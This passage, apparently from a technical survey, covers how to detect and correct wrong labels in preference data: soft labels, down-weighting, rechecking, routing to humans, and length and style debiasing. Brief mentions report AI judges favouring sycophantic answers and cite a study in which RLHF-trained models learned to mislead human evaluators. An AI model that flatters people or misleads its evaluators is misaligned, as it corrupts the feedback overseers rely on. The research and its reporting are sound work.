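A developer who is unsure about a label can also keep it but trust it less. A soft label replaces "A is better" with, for example, "A is better with 70% probability". The cDPO method described earlier trains on soft labels. If the model currently gives A a probability of p, the push toward A is 0.7 − p, so training settles where p is 0.7.

Down-weighting multiplies the loss on the recorded label by a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.4, the push toward A is 0.4 × (1 − p), which equals the soft label's push of 0.2 when p is 50%. When p is 90%, the soft label pulls the model back toward 70%, but the down-weighted label still pushes it slightly further toward A.

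The two methods also differ when a label is as likely to be wrong as right. A 50% soft label trains the model to treat the two responses as equally good, which is appropriate for a real tie. A weight of zero effectively drops the pair, which is better when one response clearly beats the other but the developer doesn't know which.

Down-weighting is safer than flipping when the developer is unsure of the detector's precision. Suppose it could be 60% or 40% on 300 flagged labels. The next table counts right labels minus wrong ones, multiplied by their weight in training:

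| Response | Precision is 60% | Precision is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | −60 | +60 |
| Flip | +60 | −60 |
| Weight of one half | −30 | +30 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the weight to one half limits the loss to 30, compared with 60 for a mistaken flip. But a developer with good evidence that precision is well above one half gives up a real gain by not flipping.

Like FA-DPO, RW-DPO builds the one-half rule into its loss. It gives each label a reliability weight between 1 (full trust) and 0 (full reversal), and a label weighted at one half has no effect. The researchers reversed labels in simulations where flips were obvious and 91% of the flags were correct. On the language model, where at most half of the flags were correct, they chose settings that kept every weight above one half, so the method only reduced the influence of suspect labels.

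They measured the results against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, where 50% means equally good. DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5% as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. RW-DPO stayed between 53.4% and 55.1%. But PLC-DPO, which partly reverses labels, did equally well, and its corrections were no more common on the reversed labels than chance would predict. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had reversed nothing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from gentler training in general and not from finding the wrong labels. (*PLC-DPO* itself reports an AUC of 0.73 for distinguishing reversed labels from the rest with 20% reversed, so its corrections may be better aimed in other settings.)

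*PLC-DPO* also directly compares flipping with down-weighting. On four sets of test prompts, the full method averaged a 59.0% win rate against DPO, while a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs averaged 53.4%. This favors flipping, but the four sets were chosen because they showed the clearest trend. On MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, which were left out of this comparison, the full method lost to DPO, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%. Each result comes from a single training run.

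*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test that, unlike those two, flips labels according to a feature of the responses. The researchers used length, creating a bias toward shorter answers, and tested a method that gives less weight to pairs whose margins are easily disturbed. Those pairs contained a disproportionate share of the noisy labels. As with FA-DPO, though, the researchers had introduced the errors themselves.

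### How good does the checker have to be?

If a fraction π of n suspect labels are wrong, leaving them alone keeps πn errors and flipping them all leaves (1 − π)n. Having a checker with accuracy a relabel them all leaves (1 − a)n. Checking therefore leaves fewer errors than flipping when a is greater than π, and fewer than leaving the labels alone when a is greater than 1 − π.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. When only 2% of labels were wrong, the detector in the previous section flagged 14 wrong labels and 196 right ones. A checker who is right 90% of the time would leave 21 wrong labels among those 210, up from 14. The developer could instead ask a second checker whenever the first disagrees with the recorded label, and change the label only if both disagree with it. If the checkers' errors are independent, this takes about 32 extra judgments and leaves about 5 wrong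 labels.

A 90% success rate may also be optimistic, because flagged pairs tend to be hard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on knowledge, long documents and deception. The majority vote was right on 49.9% of all the questions, but on only 28.4% of those where an AI was least confident. Many of the questions had more than two answer options, so these percentages don't carry over to preference labels. Still, a checker's accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably a poor guide to their accuracy on flagged ones.

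Checkers should also judge the pair without seeing anyone else's answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and checking facts. On questions that an AI had answered wrongly, groups of three people without help were right 36.7% of the time. Groups who saw the AI's three leading answers with reasons were right only 20.6% of the time, even though the researchers hid how the AI ranked those answers. The comparison is observational, but it suggests that a checker who sees the detector's verdict may just agree with it.

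Skywork's trained annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair and cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those prices, rechecking the 300 flagged labels would cost $30 to $210, compared with $100 to $700 for all 1,000.

Corrected labels can have little effect on training when they are mixed with unchecked ones, so rechecking can work much better in combination with down-weighting or dropping. In one test of RLTHF, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues added human labels over five rounds but gave them no extra weight and kept the doubtful AI labels in training. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%. When they repeated each human label four times and held back doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached 87.7%. The "human" labels here include those that a reward model had reversed.

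### Sending pairs to people or to an AI

When an AI supplies most of the labels, the developer has to decide which pairs to send to a human annotator. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues made this decision by using features of the prompt and the two responses to predict how much a human label would improve on the AI's. This task is similar to predicting which labels are wrong.

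That benefit depends on both the person and the AI. Shi and colleagues had people and an AI answer the same 3,957 questions, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Replacing the AI's answer with the human one helps only in the top right cell, where the AI is wrong and the human is right. A perfect detector of AI errors would send people every question in the right-hand column, 34.7% of the total, and they would get most of those wrong too. A perfect detector of human errors would flag the bottom row, where the human is wrong. A router that has learned where human labels help therefore can't identify which human labels are wrong.

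Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, develop a more recent way of choosing pairs for human labeling. One language model predicts which response a particular person would prefer, and three others make the same prediction. If p is the first model's probability for response A and μ is the average of the others, the pair's score is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

The score estimates the squared error in the first model's prediction, p. When p is 90%, the score is 0.09 if the other models also predict 90%, but 0.57 if they predict 30%. When p is 50%, the score is 0.25 whatever the others predict. A human label is therefore most valuable where the first model is confident and the others disagree with it. The method also gives priority to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly, and to any group the developer chooses to favor.

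With correct labels for 20% of the pairs, the models closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on only correct labels. But the preferences in this test were synthetic, and the method can't identify annotator errors because its formula sets a pair's error to zero once a person has labeled it.

Routing has brought smaller gains where people made real mistakes. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), sending the AI's least confident judgments to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained only 0.4 points across a wider range of tasks. Shi and colleagues found that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people would do better. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources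 for everything.

### Relabeling from separate ratings

Elhassan and colleagues propose flipping a clinician's choice between two medical answers if the clinician rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. This rule needs no prediction. At the contradiction rates reported earlier, it would reverse about 206 to 315 of the 5,168 choices with ratings. When the researchers recalculate the ranking of the language models with the flipped choices, several of the more cautious models move up. They don't train a model on the flipped labels.

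A rule about length or tone relies on a pattern across many pairs, which can fail in any particular pair or reverse in another dataset, as it did with the lawyers. A rule based on a clinician's ratings works more like a second check by the same person, because the clinician has judged the two answers in question on the quality that the reference standard names. If those ratings are the standard, every label the rule flips is wrong by definition, so its precision is 100%.

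When a clinician's choice and rating conflict, the rating could be the mistake, so flipping the label reduces errors only if the rating is right in more than half of these conflicts. Clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about most other criteria, which is a reason for caution. As described, the rule could also override a sensible choice, because it would flip a label even if the chosen answer was two points more accurate and only one point less harmless.

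The new ranking can't settle this, because it comes from the same ratings that justified the flips. The second clinician suggested earlier would need to rate only the few hundred contradictory pairs to show whether the ratings or the choices were right more often.

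## What can correcting labels by length and style damage?

Longer responses are often better, so correcting labels until annotators' preference for length disappears can create as many errors as it removes. It can also overrule people who had good reasons for their choice.

### Correcting too far

Suppose the longer response is truly better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators choose it in 700. At least 100 of their labels must be wrong. A developer who thinks length should make no difference flips 200 of the 700 labels to get an even split. Only 500 labels now favor the longer response, so at least 100 of the 600 pairs in which it is better have the wrong label, even if the flips corrected every label that was wrong before.

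If the annotators made exactly 100 errors and the developer picks the 200 labels at random from the 700, about 29 flips correct an error and 171 create one, so the number of wrong labels rises from 100 to about 243. Aiming for the true figure of 600 also adds errors, because the developer still wouldn't know which labels to change. Flipping 100 labels at random corrects about 14 and spoils about 86, which leaves about 171 wrong.

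The developer still needs the true figure to avoid overcorrecting, and can estimate it by checking a random sample of pairs against the reference standard. An estimate of 60% from only 100 pairs would barely rule out a true figure of 50%.

How often the longer response is better can differ between prompts. Suppose half the pairs answer requests for explanations, where the longer response is better 80% of the time, and half answer simple factual questions, where it is better 40% of the time. The overall rate is 60%, but a developer who enforced that rate on both kinds of prompt would favor short explanations and long factual answers too often. The right rate can also change completely with the source of the responses, as it did when the weaker legal documents were replaced with longer versions.

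### When the corrector likes style more than people do

Developers often let a reward model or an AI judge decide which labels to flip. That model may share the annotators' weakness, or have it more strongly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people on pairs built to isolate one feature at a time. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 queries for each:

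1. GPT-4o answered the query.
2. It rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance making it longer while changing nothing else.
3. It rewrote that version again to remove the feature.
4. People and models chose between the two rewritten versions.

Rewriting can change a text in unintended ways. The second rewrite makes these changes less likely to explain the choice, because both versions being compared have been rewritten.

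Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The AI judges chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people were about evenly split. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often.

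Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. If a developer had used these models to relabel the length pairs in order to reduce a preference for length, at least 26 of every 100 labels would have moved from the shorter version to the longer one, increasing that preference.

These results don't contradict the earlier evidence that people often choose longer responses. Here the extra length was supposed to add nothing, so a reader had little reason to want it. (The separation wasn't perfect, since one of the example rewrites also adds details about which exercises to do and for how long.)

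The human majority is also an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement as an average that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. After they left out ties and three-way splits, the average for length was 71.9%, which implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the remaining pairs. The average for vagueness implies that all three agreed on about 57%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology.

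The models' preference may come partly from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models turn modest imbalances like these into stronger preferences. On the controlled pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

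An AI judge may not be neutral even if it never trained on the labels. In the EmoPrefer audit described earlier, Yang and colleagues also tested such judges. On pairs where the annotator had chosen the description from the system that usually lost, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the usual winner's description 64% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL did so 67% of the time. A developer who flipped every label that Qwen2.5-Omni disagreed with would have reversed nearly two thirds of the annotators' choices on these pairs.

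A biased corrector can still be useful if it corrects more labels than it makes wrong. A developer can check this by testing it on verified pairs before letting it change any labels. Testing it on labels that a reward model has already edited, as in the RLTHF experiments, would hide the errors it introduces.

### Teaching a model to dislike a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' biases by training them on additional pairs rather than flipping existing labels. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 examples from Chatbot Arena so that the training data also included ordinary uses of the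 feature.

The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Feature | Models chose the exaggerated version | Models disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
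| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The method clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version about 45% of the time after training, much closer to the human rate of 34%. But they agreed with people on individual pairs hardly more often than before. Flipping the right number of labels at random has the same problem, since the overall rate can improve while many individual choices stay wrong.

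The reward models' disagreement with people rose for structure and sycophancy. The researchers call this overcorrection, because the models had favored structure no more than people did and sycophancy somewhat less. Both increases could be due to chance, but overcorrection has a plausible mechanism. When a list is added to the response that was already worse, the new label can be correct every time. But because the list appears only in the losing response, a model can learn that lists are bad even where a reader would want one.

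Adding pairs in which the better response has the feature should help with this. Developers can also compare the model with people first and correct only the features it overvalues. Average disagreement across the five features still fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure of whether a model remains useful.

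Yang and colleagues took a stricter approach with EmoPrefer. They split a reward model's score into separate parts for length, the usual success of the system that wrote the response, and content. Training penalized any correlation between the content part and the other two. When used alone to predict the annotators' choices, the content part scored 50.5, where guessing scores about 50. A version trained without the penalty scored 61.3.

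The annotators' choices may have reflected little beyond style. But the researchers warn that if the better systems also wrote in a distinctive style, the penalty would have removed real differences in quality too. A version that also received the video and audio overcorrected. On pairs where the annotator had chosen the usual loser, it picked the usual winner only 42% of the time, but its overall score was 46.2, worse than guessing. It had learned to favor the usual loser rather than to judge the descriptions better.

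### Adjusting scores instead of labels

Length-controlled AlpacaEval deals with length without changing any labels. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the GPT-4 judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term measures the overall difference in strength between the two models. The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, with diminishing effect as the difference grows. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting all three, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

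Without length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. With length control, the range shrank to 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings across 38 models also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Agreement with the Arena is a limited test, though, because its voters may favor length too. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the Arena probably has biases.

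Unlike relabeling, the method keeps every original verdict, so someone can fit a better length model if the first turns out to be wrong. It also corrects only an average, so no one has to decide which verdicts were mistaken.

Length control can still treat a difference in quality as an effect of length. In one test, researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, which was appropriate because most of the answers were now useless. Simple length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well with full-length answers. Adding a penalty on large length effects reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

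Correcting for length also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is poorly defined for many queries. In its experiments, asking the same model for answers of different lengths moved the length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. The adjustment may be incomplete, or some lengths may suit these instructions better.

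### Preferences that look like errors

A detector that treats unusual choices as errors will flag labels from people who have different preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was only one of several sources of disagreement. Formatting played a part in 20% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2. Prompts with several reasonable interpretations played a part in 20% and 22%, respectively. Differences in aesthetic taste, such as over which of two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans was better, played a part in 14% and 22%.

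One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response took 356 words to list things to consider, and the other took 53 words to say that it depends on the person. Neither preference between the two responses is clearly an error. A developer who always corrected labels to favor the shorter response would train the model not to give the list, even to people who want it.

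Flipping minority choices also makes people seem to agree more than they do. If 70% of annotators prefer the short answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits their labels best when it scores that answer 0.85 higher than the other. If a developer flips the remaining 30% of labels, the data look cleaner, but every label now favors the short answer, and training can keep widening the gap without limit.

Reward models already tend to favor one response about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues found this on held-out pairs, both for models trained on majority votes and for models trained on every individual vote. They therefore built models that predict a range of possible scores for each response, and these had an AUC 0.16 higher at identifying pairs that divide people. This is a good reason to keep individual votes and to record when annotators were divided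 on a pair.

Some minority choices really are mistakes, of course, and a second look or a fact check can sometimes show which.

Another difficulty is that people often prefer one text to another for reasons they can't state. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied this with real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted, instead of paid annotations. Their collection covers 2.8 million texts in seven fields. For each of 42 tasks, they compared models that used only named criteria, checked by programs or scored by a language model, with models that also learned from the full text.

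The full-text models usually predicted the decisions better than the named criteria did. For story upvotes, the named criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full text 0.792. The difference remained after attempts to add more criteria, write them better and use stronger judges. For conference papers, the researchers tested whether noisy labels could explain the difference. It was 0.136 on papers whose reviewers were unanimous and 0.125 on contested ones. Dividing the papers into thirds by reviewer disagreement gave differences of 0.110, 0.092 and 0.162. The researchers conclude that the results don't support label noise as the explanation.

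That conclusion rests on one task and somewhat mixed results. It is plausible for random mistakes, which no model can predict from the text, but a model can learn a shared bias. The researchers removed many suspected biases before comparing the models, but any bias they missed would count as an unstated preference. They don't claim to have shown that the difference is tacit knowledge.

Surface style is unlikely to explain most of the full-text model's advantage over the named criteria on stories. In a further test, the researchers replaced each story with a 60-word description, which removed its original length and formatting. A model trained on these descriptions kept 77% of that advantage, so much of what the criteria missed was in what happened in the story and how it came across.

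A developer who relabeled pairs to match a written list of criteria would probably lose some of these preferences. When the full-text model and the criteria model picked different stories from the same group, the full-text model picked the readers' favorite 1.5 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also point out that controlling for length changes what a model predicts. It then predicts what people choose among texts of similar length, and no longer measures a preference for more or less detail.

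### Corrections that stop working

A model trained on corrected labels learns to write the kind of responses that the correction favors. When those responses are then used in new preference pairs, the old relation between length and label error may no longer hold.

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because, on the data they examined, people had biases similar to the automatic judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems gained far more from these biases than they probably could have with human judges. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through preference training, which suggests that those models had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

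A correction can fail even if the annotators don't change. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with a large difference in length, annotators erred 12% of the time when the longer response was better and 50% of the time when it was worse. Suppose the new model has learned to write at length mainly when it has something to add:

| | Labels for the longer response that are wrong | Labels for the shorter response that are wrong |
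|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better in 50% of pairs | 36% | 19% |
| Longer response is better in 80% of pairs | 12% | 49% |

A detector built on the first row flags labels that prefer the longer response. On the new pairs, those labels are more reliable than the ones that prefer the shorter response, which the detector doesn't flag even though almost half of them are wrong.

People may also find the new responses harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that human evaluators made more errors judging a model's answers after the model was trained on preferences than before.

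### Safeguards

Before changing any labels, a developer should verify a random sample that covers the main kinds of prompt and includes labels the detector didn't flag. They should keep part of that sample out of the detector's tuning and use that part to test the corrected labels.

The developer should also measure error rates separately for labels that favor the longer response and labels that favor the shorter one. In the example at the start of this section, annotators could choose the longer response 700 times by making 100 errors, all in its favor, or by making 200 errors, 150 favoring the longer response and 50 favoring the shorter one. In the first case, 14% of labels for the longer response are wrong and none of the labels for the shorter one are. In the second, the rates are 21% and 17%, so there is little reason to suspect one group more than the other. Verifying 200 labels from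 each group would usually distinguish the two cases. The same approach works for tone, citations or any other signed feature. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend separate results for pairs where the label contradicts the style cue.

The dataset should keep the original labels next to the corrected ones, along with each annotator's vote and a record of what triggered each correction. A developer can then undo an overcorrection without paying for new annotations. They can also train on each version and compare the results.

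Finally, a correction needs retesting on pairs written by the new model, with freshly verified labels. A detector's own estimate of the error rate isn't enough, as *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) shows with image labels. When researchers added visual noise to held-out images, an estimate based on how often a model disagreed with the labels overstated the share of wrong training labels by 13 to 19 percentage points on one dataset, even though the training labels hadn't changed. Similarly, if a detector flags more preference labels after a model update, the cause could be unfamiliar responses rather than worse annotation, and a developer would have to check some of the labels to find out.
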